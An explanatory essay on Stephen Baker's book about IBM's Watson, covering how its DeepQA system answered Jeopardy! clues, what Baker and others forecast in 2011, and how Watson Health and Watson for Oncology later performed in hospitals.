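# Stephen Baker's expectations for IBM Watson, compared with Watson Health and later AI

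## Stephen Baker's book and how Watson answered questions

Watson was a question-answering computer that IBM built to play *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz show. In a match broadcast in February 2011, it beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the show's best players ever. Its task, answering ordinary English questions on any subject, is known as open-domain question answering. IBM hoped to use the same technology in medicine, law and customer service. The company later gave the Watson name to many other products, including those of Watson Health, a business unit it launched in 2015. It agreed to sell the unit's assets in 2022.

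The journalist Stephen Baker followed the people who built the original Watson and told their story in *Final Jeopardy: Man vs. Machine and the Quest to Know Everything* (2011). He finished all but the last chapter before anyone knew whether Watson would win, so the book also records what people expected of the machine before it became famous.

### The book

Baker had spent a decade as senior technology writer at BusinessWeek and had published one book, *The Numerati*. He told Planet MySQL that he heard about Watson over lunch at IBM, a few weeks before he left the magazine, and that his only fear was that another writer had got to the story first. Nobody had, and IBM gave him what The Marginalian's *Final Jeopardy* (2011) calls "rare access". He spent a year with the engineers.

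IBM did not ask to approve Baker's text. He thought the company could be relaxed because readers would see its team advancing the field even if the machine lost. The producers of *Jeopardy!* worried more, and Baker had to send them a long list of the facts about the show that he meant to print. Although IBM did not edit the book, Baker still relied on the company for what he saw of the project.

The book's publishing schedule was unusual for its time. Baker signed the contract on 26 January 2010 and delivered everything except the ending by early November. The e-book came out on 26 January 2011 with eleven chapters, but without the result of the match. Baker explained in *Final Jeopardy in “updateable” e-book* that buyers would get the last chapter as a free update on 17 February, the day after the final broadcast and the same day the printed book would reach shops. He wanted people to watch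 the match already knowing Watson's strengths and its "gaping vulnerabilities".

### The match

A *Jeopardy!* clue is a statement, and the contestant replies with the question it answers. Three players compete over a board of thirty clues in six categories. Whoever presses the buzzer first may respond, and a wrong response costs as much as a right one earns. A few hidden clues, the Daily Doubles, let one player bet without competing for the buzzer. Each game ends with Final Jeopardy, a single clue that everyone must bet on and answer.

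IBM hosted the contest on 14 January 2011 at its research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York. David Ferrucci, the computer scientist who led the project, was in the audience with executives, clients and his own team. Ferrucci (2013) describes the win as the end of almost four years' work. The show broadcast the two games over three evenings a month later. Markoff (2011), in *Computer Wins on ‘Jeopardy!’*, reported that Watson and Rutter were tied at $5,000 after the first evening and that Watson pulled far ahead on the second. The final totals were $77,147 for Watson, $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter.

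The margin makes the contest look more one-sided than it was. IBM's researchers conceded to Markoff that if Jennings had won one more key Daily Double late in the match, the last clue might have decided it. Watson was also quick on the buzzer, getting there first on 24 of 30 clues in one round. When its confidence was high, it could press within 10 milliseconds of the signal light. Humans can match that only by anticipating the light, and they lose about a quarter of a second if they press too early. Rutter and Jennings did not think this was necessarily unfair.

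The 56 practice matches that Watson played in the autumn of 2010 against contestants of tournament-of-champions standard are a better guide to its playing strength. According to Baker's *What's up with Watson?*, it won nearly seven in ten, and its weakest point was Final Jeopardy, where the clues tend to be more complex.

### What the engineers had to improve on

IBM already had a question-answering system, PIQUANT, which ranked among the better entrants in an annual research competition even though it got only about a third of the questions right. *Jeopardy!* clues were much harder. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010), the team's main technical paper, reports that PIQUANT answered 13 percent correctly in a test on 500 of them. Baker's book puts this at 30 percent, but the paper is the safer source. Even on the 5 percent of clues where its confidence was highest, PIQUANT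 was right less than half the time.

Ferrucci also wanted to know whether a lone hacker could embarrass IBM by doing the job cheaply. He gave a new recruit, James Fan, one month to build a rival machine alone. Fan relied on Google and Wikipedia, and his program did almost as well as PIQUANT by several measures. But Baker writes in *Could Watson Have Been Defeated by Homebrew?* that Fan ran out of time to build a way to estimate how likely an answer was to be right. A program needs that estimate to decide when to buzz, because every wrong answer on *Jeopardy!* costs money.

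This is why the team measured the share of clues a system chooses to answer together with its precision, the share of those clues it gets right. Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate the point with two imaginary systems that would each get 40 percent of clues right if they had to answer all of them. If each may answer only 50 clues out of 100, a system with perfect confidence estimates picks 50 that include all 40 it would get right, so its precision is 80 percent. A system with no useful estimates picks its 50 at random, and its precision stays at 40 percent.

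### From clue to answer

The team's solution was DeepQA, the software design inside Watson. DeepQA considers multiple readings of a clue, produces many candidate answers, gathers evidence for each, and uses a trained statistical model to choose among them.

Long before the game, engineers began loading Watson with encyclopedias, dictionaries, newswire articles, literary works and other text, because it could not use the web during play. They then expanded this collection with software that took a source document, retrieved related web pages, cut them into short passages and kept the informative ones.

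When a clue arrived, Watson first analysed its grammar and looked for the word that showed what type of answer was needed. In a chess clue that mentions "this maneuver", for example, the answer should be a maneuver. Answer types were too varied for a tidy list, since the researchers found 2,500 of them in a sample of 20,000 clues, and about 12 percent of clues named no type. Looking up the answer in a database worked for fewer than 2 percent of clues, so Watson had to rely mostly on text that people had written for other people.

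The analysis also checked for clues that contained one question inside another. In one, the answer was the most northerly of the four countries that had no diplomatic relations with the United States. Baker's *The programmer's dilemma* describes how the program split this clue in two, found the four countries (Bhutan, Cuba, Iran and North Korea), compared their coordinates and arrived at North Korea.

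Watson then sent several differently worded queries to several search engines and extracted possible answers from the results, such as the title of an article or a name in a passage. This stage was designed to collect many candidates, typically several hundred, though most were useless. For about 85 percent of clues, the right answer was among the top 250. For the rest, Watson had almost no chance of answering correctly, because later stages could only choose from the candidates the search had found. A quick test that needed little computation then cut the list to roughly a hundred.

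Watson ran a separate search for each remaining candidate, looking for passages that contained both the candidate and the words of the clue. More than 50 scoring programs then rated the evidence in different ways. Ferrucci and colleagues give the example of a clue about a man who received a presidential pardon on 8 September 1974, for which Watson had found a sentence saying that Ford pardoned Nixon on that date. A scorer that counts shared words rates "Ford" about as highly as "Nixon". A scorer that compares grammatical structure rates "Nixon" higher, because the clue asks who received the pardon. Other scorers checked dates and places. For a clue about someone who took a job as a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, a date check counted against Thoreau, who was born in 1817, but not against Cervantes.

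The scorers' results often conflicted, so the system needed a way to weigh them. The engineers ran Watson on large numbers of old clues with known answers, then trained a model on the results to learn how much weight to give each score for each kind of clue. An algorithm that rearranges letters, for example, is the most useful one for an anagram but produces gibberish for nearly everything else. Speaking to Gareth Cook in *Watson, the Computer Jeopardy! Champion, and the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Baker called the result "a product of agnostics", meaning that the team had no favourite theory of language and kept whatever worked.

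Before the final ranking, Watson merged candidates that were different names for the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combined their evidence instead of ranking them separately. The model then ranked the candidates and gave the top one a confidence score, which estimated the chance that it was right. Strategy software used that score and the state of the game to decide whether to buzz. The whole process took two hours per clue on a single processor. Watson spread the work over 2,880 processor cores, which cut the time to two to six seconds, according to the slides *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, 2010).

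### How accurate it was

In an interview with Sophie Roell, *The best books on Watson*, Baker said Watson got "80%" of questions right, and a little later said "about 85%". The higher figure most likely refers to Watson's precision when it answered only the 70 percent of clues on which it was most confident, which had reached about 85 percent by 2010, according to the technical paper. For every hundred clues, that means about 60 correct answers, around ten wrong answers and thirty clues left unanswered.

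| Player or system | Clues answered | Correct among those answered |
|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT, most confident answers only | 5% | 47% |
| PIQUANT, all clues | 100% | 13% |
| DeepQA, end of 2008 | 70% | about 70% |
| DeepQA, 2010 | 70% | about 85% |
| Typical winning contestants | 40–50% | 85–95% |
| Ken Jennings, 2004 winning streak | 62% | 92% |

The figures come from Ferrucci and colleagues, and the human rows are not quite comparable with the others. Jennings and other winners could answer only when they beat two opponents to the buzzer, while the software in the laboratory tests could answer whenever its confidence was high enough. The comparison therefore somewhat favors Watson on the number of clues answered. The improvement from PIQUANT to Watson is still very large, and it took about three years.

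### The Toronto answer

Watson's best-known mistake came at the end of the first game, when the Final Jeopardy category was "U.S. Cities". The clue described a city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a World War II battle. The answer is Chicago, whose airports are O'Hare and Midway. Jennings and Rutter both got it. Watson responded "What is Toronto?????", and the five question marks indicated low confidence.

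The trouble began with the category, though to most viewers it looked as if Watson did not know where Toronto was. The word "city" appears only in the heading, not in the clue, and Watson had learned from past games not to rely on headings. Baker gave Roell the example of a category about American novelists with a clue about a masterpiece featuring Holden Caulfield. The right answer is a book, *The Catcher in the Rye*, so a program that insisted on a novelist would get it wrong. Ferrucci similarly told Markoff that, in the data, clues under "U.S. cities" had answers that were countries, European cities, people and mayors. According to Rashid (2011), in *IBM’s Watson Wins in ‘Jeopardy,’ Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography*, Ferrucci thought that Watson would have given American cities more weight if the phrase "U.S. city" had been in the clue.

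Watson had software for checking whether one place lies inside another. But its result was only one score among many, and it could count for little when the system gave so little weight to the requirement that the city be American. Other evidence made the answer even less clear, because several American towns are called Toronto and the Canadian city has a baseball team in the American League.

Strong evidence for Chicago would have outweighed all this, but Watson never found any. Baker guessed that the program failed to connect the Battle of Midway with the airport. The wording cannot have helped either, since the second half of the clue leaves out both "airport" and "is named". Baker says Toronto had airports named after heroes of the First World War, which is close enough to the clue for a word-matching program to pick up. Both cities scored low. Toronto came first, with a confidence of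 about 30 percent, and Chicago came second.

Baker argued that a Canadian city could win because Watson had low confidence in all its candidates. If an American city had scored highly, the doubtful foreign one would have dropped out of contention, but among weak candidates a small advantage was enough to put a wrong answer first. He still defended the design, because a program that used a fixed list of female names to rule out women would never consider Alice Cooper as the male rock star behind "School's Out". DeepQA lets strong evidence override an apparent mismatch, but it occasionally gives an absurd answer when the evidence is thin. IBM knew of this danger and had set up a group, the "dumb team", to steer Watson away from embarrassing errors. It had even considered having the machine reply "I don't know".

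Watson's score of 30 percent for "Toronto" would probably have kept it from buzzing on an ordinary clue, but Final Jeopardy requires an answer. The mistake cost only $947 out of $36,681. Contestants place their Final Jeopardy bets after seeing the category but before seeing the clue, so the bet cannot have depended on Watson's confidence in "Toronto", and Ferrucci can't have been quite right to praise it as a sign that the system had recognised its own ignorance. A small bet may well have been sensible anyway for a player so far ahead.

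### Where the process stopped

A confidence score measured how well the evidence supported an answer, but Watson could not necessarily do anything further with that answer. Baker illustrated this to Cook by comparing Watson with HALO, a project backed by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen to teach a computer enough chemistry to pass a high-school exam. HALO's builders entered the relationships between chemicals directly, so the program could reason from them. Watson could easily find the temperature at which water freezes, Baker said, but "could draw no conclusions from it". However, HALO was expensive to teach and useless outside the small field it had been taught.

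Baker's wording is a little too strong, because Watson did draw conclusions of a kind, such as that Thoreau could not have collected taxes in 1594, or which of four countries was the most northerly. But it made these small inferences only to choose an answer to the clue. The process ended once Watson had ranked the candidates, and no part of DeepQA drew further conclusions from the winning answer.

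## What IBM, Baker and the doubters expected in 2011

IBM chose *Jeopardy!* partly because Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had brought the company enormous publicity but no product. Skill at chess did not carry over to business problems. Thompson (2010) reports in *What Is I.B.M.’s Watson?* that executives wanted the next challenge to also meet a real need, and they thought answering questions would do so.

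### IBM's plans

The commercial argument was that companies had more text than their employees could read. Lawyers had to search case law for precedents. Help-desk workers searched product databases while annoyed customers waited, and the cost of those calls often wiped out the profits of technology companies with thin margins. In slides from 2010, Ferrucci and colleagues also listed government, regulatory compliance, publishing and healthcare. Baker told Cook that IBM believed Watson could help any company that had to draw evidence or conclusions from large numbers of documents. Baker's own forecast was more modest.

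The best reason to believe IBM was that DeepQA worked from ordinary text. A company entering a new industry could load the documents already used there instead of building a database of the industry's facts by hand. Katharine Frase, an IBM vice president of research, described two uses for Watson to Moyer in *Watson Looks for Work*. Callers to a help desk often describe a fault in words that the person answering doesn't understand, and Watson could translate them into "engineerese". It could also help a small-town doctor investigate a strange set of symptoms. IBM hoped to build prototypes by the end of 2011, and Frase said the hardest problem was choosing among all the possible projects.

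Cost was an obvious objection, since Watson needed ten racks of servers to answer within a few seconds. But an IBM representative said in Xconomy's *Five Questions for IBM on Watson, Jeopardy, and Real-World Applications* (2011) that many customers would happily wait ten minutes or half an hour. One customer had analyses that took two years and would have been glad of an answer in a week. A slower Watson could run on less hardware, and hardware was getting cheaper. The representative was less sure whether other parts of the system, such as the software that placed Watson's bets, had any use outside the game.

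The plan for medicine soon became the most prominent of these. On 17 February 2011 IBM (2011) announced a research agreement with Nuance, a maker of speech-recognition software. A doctor considering a diagnosis would use Nuance's software to ask Watson a question, and Watson would search textbooks, journals and earlier cases for evidence. Physicians at Columbia University would identify problems in medical practice where the technology might help, and those at the University of Maryland would work out how it should interact with doctors and nurses.

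The two companies expected their first commercial products in 18 to 24 months, or between August 2012 and February 2013. Scientific American's *Paging Dr. Watson* reported only the early end of that range, "as soon as 18 months".

### The medical demonstration

By March 2011, Herbert Chase, a professor of clinical medicine at Columbia, had spent about a year testing Watson with two students. They typed in symptoms such as fever, weight loss, joint pain and a rash, judged the illnesses Watson suggested, and reported the mistakes to IBM's programmers. In an interview for *Watson computer's ability to diagnose illness tested* (Uhl, 2011), Chase called the suggestions "incredibly accurate" but gave no figures.

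The Associated Press saw the system at work in May. Fitzgerald (2011), in *'Jeopardy!'-winning computer delving into medicine*, describes a fictional patient with an eye problem. The presenters revealed the patient's details a few at a time, including blurred vision, a family history of arthritis and a home in Connecticut. Watson's leading diagnosis changed from uveitis (inflammation inside the eye) to Behçet's disease (an inflammatory disorder of the blood vessels) and then to Lyme disease (a tick-borne infection), to which it assigned 73 percent confidence.

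Watson then suggested the antibiotic doxycycline. When the presenters added that the patient was pregnant and allergic to penicillin, it switched to cefuroxime. The change makes medical sense because doctors usually avoid doxycycline in pregnancy and the allergy rules out amoxicillin, the usual substitute.

The demonstration is decent evidence that Watson could revise its answers as new facts came in, which *Jeopardy!* had never required because contestants see the whole clue at once. It is very weak evidence of accuracy. The patient was invented, and Connecticut is a strong hint because Lyme disease is named after a town there. Chase himself recalled asking which drug to use and getting a person's name. One case also can't show whether a confidence of 73 percent is sound. That would require checking many diagnoses with that score and finding that about 73 in every hundred were correct.

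Chase still had a good argument for the general approach. Doctors tend to fix on one diagnosis and stop considering others, a habit known as anchoring. He pointed out that even if a patient has a 95 percent chance of one disease, there is a 5 percent chance of something else, which doctors often forget. He therefore wanted Watson's top five diagnoses and did not much care about their order.

He also wanted Watson to read patients' blogs. Years earlier, he had suspected that the cholesterol drug Lipitor was keeping him awake. He found nothing about it in textbooks or journals, but then found other patients complaining of the same thing online. Blogs also contain many mistaken explanations, so Watson would have needed a reliable way to identify them.

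At the time of the demonstration, IBM was perhaps two years from selling a medical Watson, a few months later than the latest date it had given in February. Dan Pelino, its general manager for healthcare, imagined doctors consulting Watson through a hand-held device, and said hospitals would not have to buy a complete system. Michael Yuan, a consultant who had worked with IBM, wondered whether hospitals would pay a couple of million dollars. He also warned that doctors do not use a tool that takes more than two minutes to answer, so a slower, cheaper version that might suit a business would not have suited a clinic.

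### What Baker forecast

Baker wrote *Dr. House, the computer?* in the autumn of 2010, while preparing the *Final Jeopardy* chapter "Watson Looks for Work". The piece described the idea that Watson would "spawn smaller and cheaper specialists", each answering questions for one industry. He thought medicine was among the most promising fields. His wording doesn't make clear whether the idea was his or IBM's.

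He was more definite about where Watson would start, telling Cook that its most likely first job was on technology help desks. He did not explain why, but the choice was reasonable. A help desk deals with a limited range of products, the answers are mostly in manuals, and a wrong answer usually does less harm than it would in a hospital. Scientific American reported that IBM was also in talks with an electronics retailer about a version of Watson that would advise shoppers and give technical support.

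In his Los Angeles Times essay "I'll take human ingenuity for $2,000", Baker wrote that machines like Watson would "no doubt displace people who are paid to answer questions", probably starting in call centers. But he thought people would adjust by moving to work the machines could not do, as they had after tractors, cotton gins and spell-checking software. Workers as a whole have adjusted in the past, but that doesn't mean the same people who lose their jobs will find better ones. Baker sounded less cheerful when he told Cook that workers who failed to come up with original ideas were "likely to be displaced by machines".

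Baker described Watson's use in medicine most fully in The Boston Globe's *After Jeopardy!* (2011). In his example, a patient has puzzling symptoms, and Watson searches hundreds of thousands of articles and case studies. It returns six possible diagnoses, each with a confidence level and links to the evidence. Two may be far-fetched, and the doctors can rule out a few others. If even one leads them toward a plausible answer they had not considered, Baker wrote, "the machine will have done its job".

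Baker shrewdly treated everything Watson produced as a suggestion for people to check, because the machine was too unreliable to diagnose patients alone. In practice games it had said that a butterfly's diet was "kosher" and mistaken Oliver Twist for the Pet Shop Boys. Baker also wrote that there was "no guarantee" Watson would supply the technology for all the industries IBM had in mind, because competitors or IBM itself might build something cheaper, smarter or more flexible. Boing Boing's *What Watson might do after crushing humankind on Jeopardy* quoted the passage about the six diagnoses without this caveat.

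A week after the broadcast, Baker told Roell that Watson had to get "a lot smarter and also a lot cheaper" before everyone could use such technology, but he was confident that they would want it. He said scientists had published some 50,000 neuroscience papers in a single year, more than any specialist could keep up with.

The boldest predictions connected with the book are not clearly Baker's. A later edition has the subtitle *The Story of Watson, the Computer That Will Transform Our World*, which is probably the publisher's wording. Open Road Media's advertising text says Watson's breakthroughs "could transform medicine, law, marketing, and even science itself". A Microsoft notice for a talk by Baker described machines like Watson "crashing into the workplace" within a year or two. The notice is unsigned, and Baker gave no such date in his interviews and essays from February 2011.

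### The limits Baker named

Baker did not think that Watson understood its answers. He wrote in the Los Angeles Times that when Watson answered "Othello", it had calculated that the name probably went with "tragedy", "captain" and "Moor", but it knew no more about what the words meant than a parrot would. Watson failed on the clue "Look in this direction and you'll see the wainscoting." Anyone who has stood in a paneled room can work out that the answer is "down", but few documents would include that fact.

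He told Roell that Watson could not have original ideas, carry on a conversation, create theories or understand how causes lead to effects. In these areas, he said, people could remain the masters "for many decades to come".

The list was a fair description of Watson in 2011, since DeepQA only ranked answers. But the phrase about decades was a forecast about every machine anyone might build, and the weaknesses of one design could not support it. Baker may not have held this view very firmly, since ten days earlier he had written that fresh ideas were uniquely human "at least for now".

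### The doctors' reservations

Eliot Siegel, a professor at Maryland's medical school who was working with IBM, thought the quiz had trained Watson for the wrong kind of problem. A *Jeopardy!* clue has one correct answer, but in medicine, he told Robertson (2011) in *After 'Jeopardy!' win, IBM program steps out*, there are several possible diagnoses, and the information is "sometimes true and sometimes not true and sometimes conflicting". Watson would have to learn to offer multiple hypotheses.

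Watson already produced a list of possible answers for every clue, so listing possible diagnoses was less of a problem than unreliable information. *Jeopardy!* clues are nearly always accurate, but a patient may forget a symptom and a record may contain an old mistake. Hospitals also had no collection of agreed diagnoses comparable to the old clues IBM had used for training.

Siegel was optimistic all the same. He thought his hospital would need at least two years before using Watson on patients, but that the technology would be "completely accepted" in medicine within ten years.

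In the Society of Hospital Medicine's *What is… Wegener’s Granulomatosis?* (2010), Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, recalled two disappointing diagnostic programs from the 1980s, DXplain and Iliad. Their lists of possible illnesses included a few that were surprising and plausible, along with many that were useless. The programs were also clumsy and expensive, and because hospitals kept records on paper, someone had to type in each patient's details a second time. The field of computer diagnosis had nearly died out by the early 1990s.

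This history is a problem for Baker's picture of the six diagnoses. The old programs sometimes met his standard by suggesting plausible illnesses that a doctor might have missed, but doctors still did not adopt them. A good suggestion has to be worth the time it takes to enter the case and reject the bad ones, and Baker did not account for that time.

Wachter nevertheless thought medical AI was ready for a comeback, and he had Watson in mind. He expected programs like it to be very good at the first step of diagnosis, which is to list the illnesses that could explain the facts about a patient (the differential diagnosis). The next step is to choose tests and interpret the results. Every test gives some false alarms and misses some real cases, so a doctor has to combine its result with how likely the illness was before the test. Wachter thought this might be easier for a computer than making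 the list.

He hoped such a program would eventually also learn from the final diagnosis of every patient in its records. It might then recognize that people who first seemed to have pneumonia or sinusitis often turned out to have Wegener's granulomatosis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels. But he saw no evidence yet that Watson was capable of judgment or empathy, and he didn't expect it to replace doctors like himself for a while.

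Jason Maude, a competitor, doubted that Watson was new. He had co-founded the company behind Isabel, a program that already suggested diagnoses to doctors in several hospital networks, and he told Fitzgerald that IBM's plan was "kind of what we've had for about 10 years". Isabel cost from a few thousand dollars a year for a family practice to $400,000 for a health system. IBM's side replied that Watson was much faster and better with everyday language, so it could recognize "difficulty swallowing" as dysphagia. Maude had a commercial interest, but his point was fair. IBM needed to show that Watson diagnosed better than Isabel, and the May demonstration did not compare them.

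### Researchers who wanted machines to reason

Some computer scientists objected to the whole approach. Baker reported in The Boston Globe that several at MIT saw Watson as a cleverly programmed dummy that did not know what it was talking about. The New Atlantis published a similar judgment, that Watson was essentially a search engine with some language processing added. Baker had partly conceded that Watson lacked understanding, but he thought this mattered only because television had presented it as a human contestant. He believed Watson could be useful as an office tool without understanding anything.

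The alternative was to give a machine knowledge in a form it could reason with, as HALO's builders had done for chemistry. In *Jeopardy, IBM, and Wolfram|Alpha*, Wolfram (2011) argued for his own company's product, which turns a question into a precise internal form and computes the answer from structured knowledge. Such a system can work out an answer that no document contains, but only where someone has already organized the knowledge, and IBM wanted to avoid that work. Specialists had done it for Isabel, carefully arranging the medical information it used. MIT Technology Review judged that doing without such preparation could be a strength or a weakness for Watson.

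IBM's approach was defensible for suggesting illnesses that a doctor might have overlooked, because matching symptoms to passages in journals can be enough to produce a good lead. Deciding between those illnesses is harder because a doctor has to ask what is causing what, and Baker had said that Watson could not understand causes. His plan therefore depended on a doctor with the time and skill to make that judgment, so it was much more limited than the transformation the publisher advertised.

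### Eight expectations

Few of these forecasts came with a test. The last column below gives a reasonable one for each.

| Speaker | Date | Claim | What would count as fulfilment |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM and Nuance | February 2011 | The first commercial medical products will be ready in 18 to 24 months | A medical product from the collaboration on sale by February 2013 |
| IBM, as Baker reported to Cook | February 2011 | Any company that draws conclusions from many documents could benefit from Watson | Customers in several industries who keep paying because the system saves them time or money |
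| Baker, to Cook | February 2011 | Technology help desks will probably be Watson's first job | Technical support as the first regular commercial use |
| Baker, in the Los Angeles Times | February 2011 | Question-answering machines will displace call-center workers first, and people will adjust | Job losses in call centers that employers trace to such machines, with the displaced workers finding other work |
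| Baker, in The Boston Globe | February 2011 | Watson could suggest illnesses that a medical team had not considered | Correct diagnoses in real cases that doctors would otherwise have missed, often enough to justify the time spent on bad suggestions |
| Baker, to Roell | February 2011 | People can stay ahead in original ideas, conversation, theories and understanding causes "for many decades to come" | Machines still clearly behind people in all four areas in the 2030s and beyond |
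| Siegel, to Robertson | February 2011 | Doctors will completely accept this kind of assistant within ten years | Routine use in ordinary medical practice by 2021 |
| Wachter, for the Society of Hospital Medicine | October 2010 | Programs like Watson may soon produce a differential diagnosis very well | Tests on real cases in which the right illness appears on the list about as often as on a good doctor's, with few useless entries |

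## Did Watson's quiz skill carry over to medicine and business?

IBM announced its first commercial medical products in February 2013, the last month of the period it had promised, but with different partners. WellPoint, a large American health insurer, had signed an agreement in September 2011. It wanted Watson to help its nurses decide whether to approve the treatments that doctors requested. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had joined in March 2012 to build an adviser on cancer treatment, which became Watson for Oncology.

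Unlike the demonstration of May 2011, neither project aimed to diagnose patients. The quiz machine itself was little use for diagnosis. Mike Barborak, a Watson engineer, said in IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* (2015) that a patient might hand over hundreds of pages of records and ask for a diagnosis, but that this "wasn't a good question for Watson to answer". IBM therefore built a separate system for each partner from a shared collection of tools. The one closest to a diagnostician, WatsonPaths at the Cleveland Clinic, still had trouble in 2015 with medical records full of errors.

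### The MD Anderson project

IBM's most expensive early failure was at MD Anderson, a University of Texas cancer center in Houston. In June 2012 the two signed a contract for the Oncology Expert Advisor, a system that was meant to combine patients' records with published research so that oncologists elsewhere could offer the same standard of care as MD Anderson's specialists. MD Anderson (2013) announced that the system would start with leukemia.

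Some doctors who tried the prototype were impressed. One leukemia specialist called its summaries of patients' histories "amazing" in 2015. But the project kept growing. According to CIO, a trade magazine, it began with a single blood disorder, added five types of leukemia after eight months and took on lung cancer two years later. The contract was extended 12 times.

The university's auditors published their findings in early 2017. The Cancer Letter's *Audit* (2017) puts the total cost at $62.1 million. Nearly $40 million of that went to IBM and over $21 million to the consulting firm PwC, almost all without the approval of the university's board. IBM had stopped supporting the system on 1 September 2016. No hospital outside MD Anderson had tested it, and the agreement then in force prohibited using it to treat patients.

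The auditors examined contracts and purchasing, and they warned readers not to treat their report as a judgment of the technology. *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum* reproduces a reply from IBM, which made the same point and added that the system had reached 90 percent accuracy in lung cancer. That figure means little without knowing what counted as a correct answer. The university's chancellor admitted that the goals had changed so often, and the paperwork was so incomplete, that nobody could tell whether the contractors had met the revised goals.

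### Watson Health and its purchases

IBM created Watson Health in April 2015, while the MD Anderson project was still running. CenterWatch's *IBM launches Watson Health Cloud, partners with Johnson & Johnson, Medtronic* describes the plan for a secure online store of health data, with Apple as another partner. IBM also bought Explorys and Phytel, which analyzed patient data, then paid $1 billion for Merge Healthcare, a maker of medical-imaging software, and $2.6 billion for Truven, which held 100 million patient records. By 2017 the unit had 7,000 employees. Much of what it sold came from the acquired companies and was not based on the computer that won *Jeopardy!*.

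### How doctors trained Watson for Oncology

Cancer treatment has nothing like the old *Jeopardy!* clues to train a system on, and for some decisions, no article or guideline contains the answer, so doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering had to supply the answers.

Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, which the medical news site STAT first published in September 2017, describes a session on bladder cancer between five IBM engineers and three oncologists. The oncologists went through one clinical scenario after another and sorted the possible treatments. Watson would show the preferred treatment in green, alternatives in orange and treatments to avoid in red. In one scenario, the cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients. The radiation oncologist wondered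 whether any treatment belonged in green when no trial supported it, but the doctors still had to choose a color.

Later sessions would reinforce these choices with real cases from the hospital. The system learned from these cases which treatments the doctors preferred, but not whether the patients who received them lived longer.

When a doctor asked for advice, Watson for Oncology searched the literature only for articles to display beside its recommendation, which came from its training. This probably explains a problem that puzzled Taewoo Kang, a breast-cancer surgeon in South Korea. Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, but the study it displayed in support was about patients whose cancer had spread there. The 2011 Watson had used evidence to choose its answer, so such a mismatch should have lowered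 the answer's score.

The training also closely resembled the hand entry of expert knowledge that IBM had wanted to avoid. Watson for Oncology needed a couple of dozen physicians, and after nearly six years the work had covered only seven types of cancer. Keeping it current was also hard. Mark Kris, the hospital's lead trainer, recalled that one conference presentation had changed the treatment of metastatic lung cancer worldwide within a week. Watson's advice could not change until people added new literature and new cases.

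Copying the judgment of excellent doctors is a reasonable aim. Andrew Seidman, another of the trainers, called the result "a very unapologetic bias" and wanted doctors who rarely saw a particular cancer to benefit from his colleagues' experience. But IBM described the product differently. A sales representative said Watson could find "even new approaches" to treatment, and the head of Watson Health said the amount of data removed any bias. At a Florida hospital that used the system, a doctor told patients they were getting "a worldwide consultation".

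### What hospitals got from it

That hospital, Jupiter Medical Center, was one of only two in the United States that had adopted Watson for Oncology when STAT investigated in 2017. A nurse there spent about 90 minutes a week typing in patients' details, the same chore that had helped cause the diagnostic programs of the 1980s to fail. For a 73-year-old with lung cancer, Watson recommended a chemotherapy regimen that the oncologists had already chosen. One of them said the accompanying articles made him more confident, but he had learned nothing new.

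The system was more popular in Asia. At Manipal Hospitals in India, a board of about 20 physicians could discuss only one case in six, so a quick second opinion on the others was useful. At Gil Medical Center in South Korea, junior doctors could point to survival rates on a screen when a senior colleague insisted on a different treatment. The biggest change came at a hospital in Mongolia with no cancer specialists, where doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100 percent of the time.

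The Mongolian hospital had the most to gain from Watson, but it was also where a mistake was least likely to be noticed. Baker had assumed that specialists would check Watson's output, but the specialists who were available to do so usually had little need for its advice.

### Two studies of agreement

Most published research measured concordance, or how often Watson's recommendation matched the choice of a panel of doctors. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018) reported excellent agreement at Manipal. *Assessing Concordance With Watson for Oncology, a Cognitive Computing Decision Support System* (Lee, Ahn and colleagues, 2018) found much less agreement at Gil.

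| | Somashekhar and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 638 breast cancers, 2014–2016 | 656 colon cancers, 2009–2016 |
| Compared with | The tumor board's choice, which the board reconsidered in 2016 if Watson had disagreed | The treatment the patient actually received |
| What counted as agreement | Watson's "recommended" or "for consideration" | Watson's "recommended" only |
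| Agreement | 93% | 48.9% |

Much of the gap comes from what each team counted as agreement. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled the published studies, seven of which gave a full breakdown. In the 1,738 cases from those seven studies, doctors chose Watson's preferred treatment 55 percent of the time. Including treatments that Watson marked "for consideration" raised agreement to 84 percent. In nearly 10 percent of cases, doctors chose a treatment that Watson advised against, and in the rest, Watson did not list their choice.

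The definition does not explain the whole gap, because even by a looser measure, Lee and colleagues found only 65.8 percent of cases acceptable. Age was one reason for the disagreement, with agreement falling from 63.8 percent for patients under 70 to 20.2 percent for older ones. Another was what Korean insurance would pay for.

The second review at Manipal must also have helped Watson. There was a fair reason for it, since some treatments had become available only after the board's first decision, and the reviewers were blinded. But the board reviewed only the cases where it had disagreed with Watson, so disagreements could become agreements, while nobody checked whether any of the original agreements had gone out of date. Three of the eleven authors worked for Watson Health, and a fourth had retired from IBM.

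Even perfect agreement with the doctors would not have shown that Watson helped anyone, because a system that always repeats their choices scores 100 percent and changes nothing. A better recommendation than the doctors' would have counted as a failure in the study, so concordance was a particularly poor test of Baker's hope that the machine would suggest something the doctors had missed. To find out whether patients benefited, researchers would have had to compare the health of patients whose doctors used Watson with that of similar patients whose doctors did not.

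Watson for Genomics, which interpreted the mutations in tumors, has a better claim to have met Baker's standard. Researchers at the University of North Carolina ran it on 1,018 patients whose cases a panel of experts had already reviewed. For 323 of them, it found potentially important mutations that the panel had not identified. Many of these simply made the patient eligible for a clinical trial, and some of those trials had only just opened. The study did not show that the patients lived longer, but keeping up with new trials is hard for doctors, and the software did it in minutes.

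### The unsafe recommendations and IBM's reply

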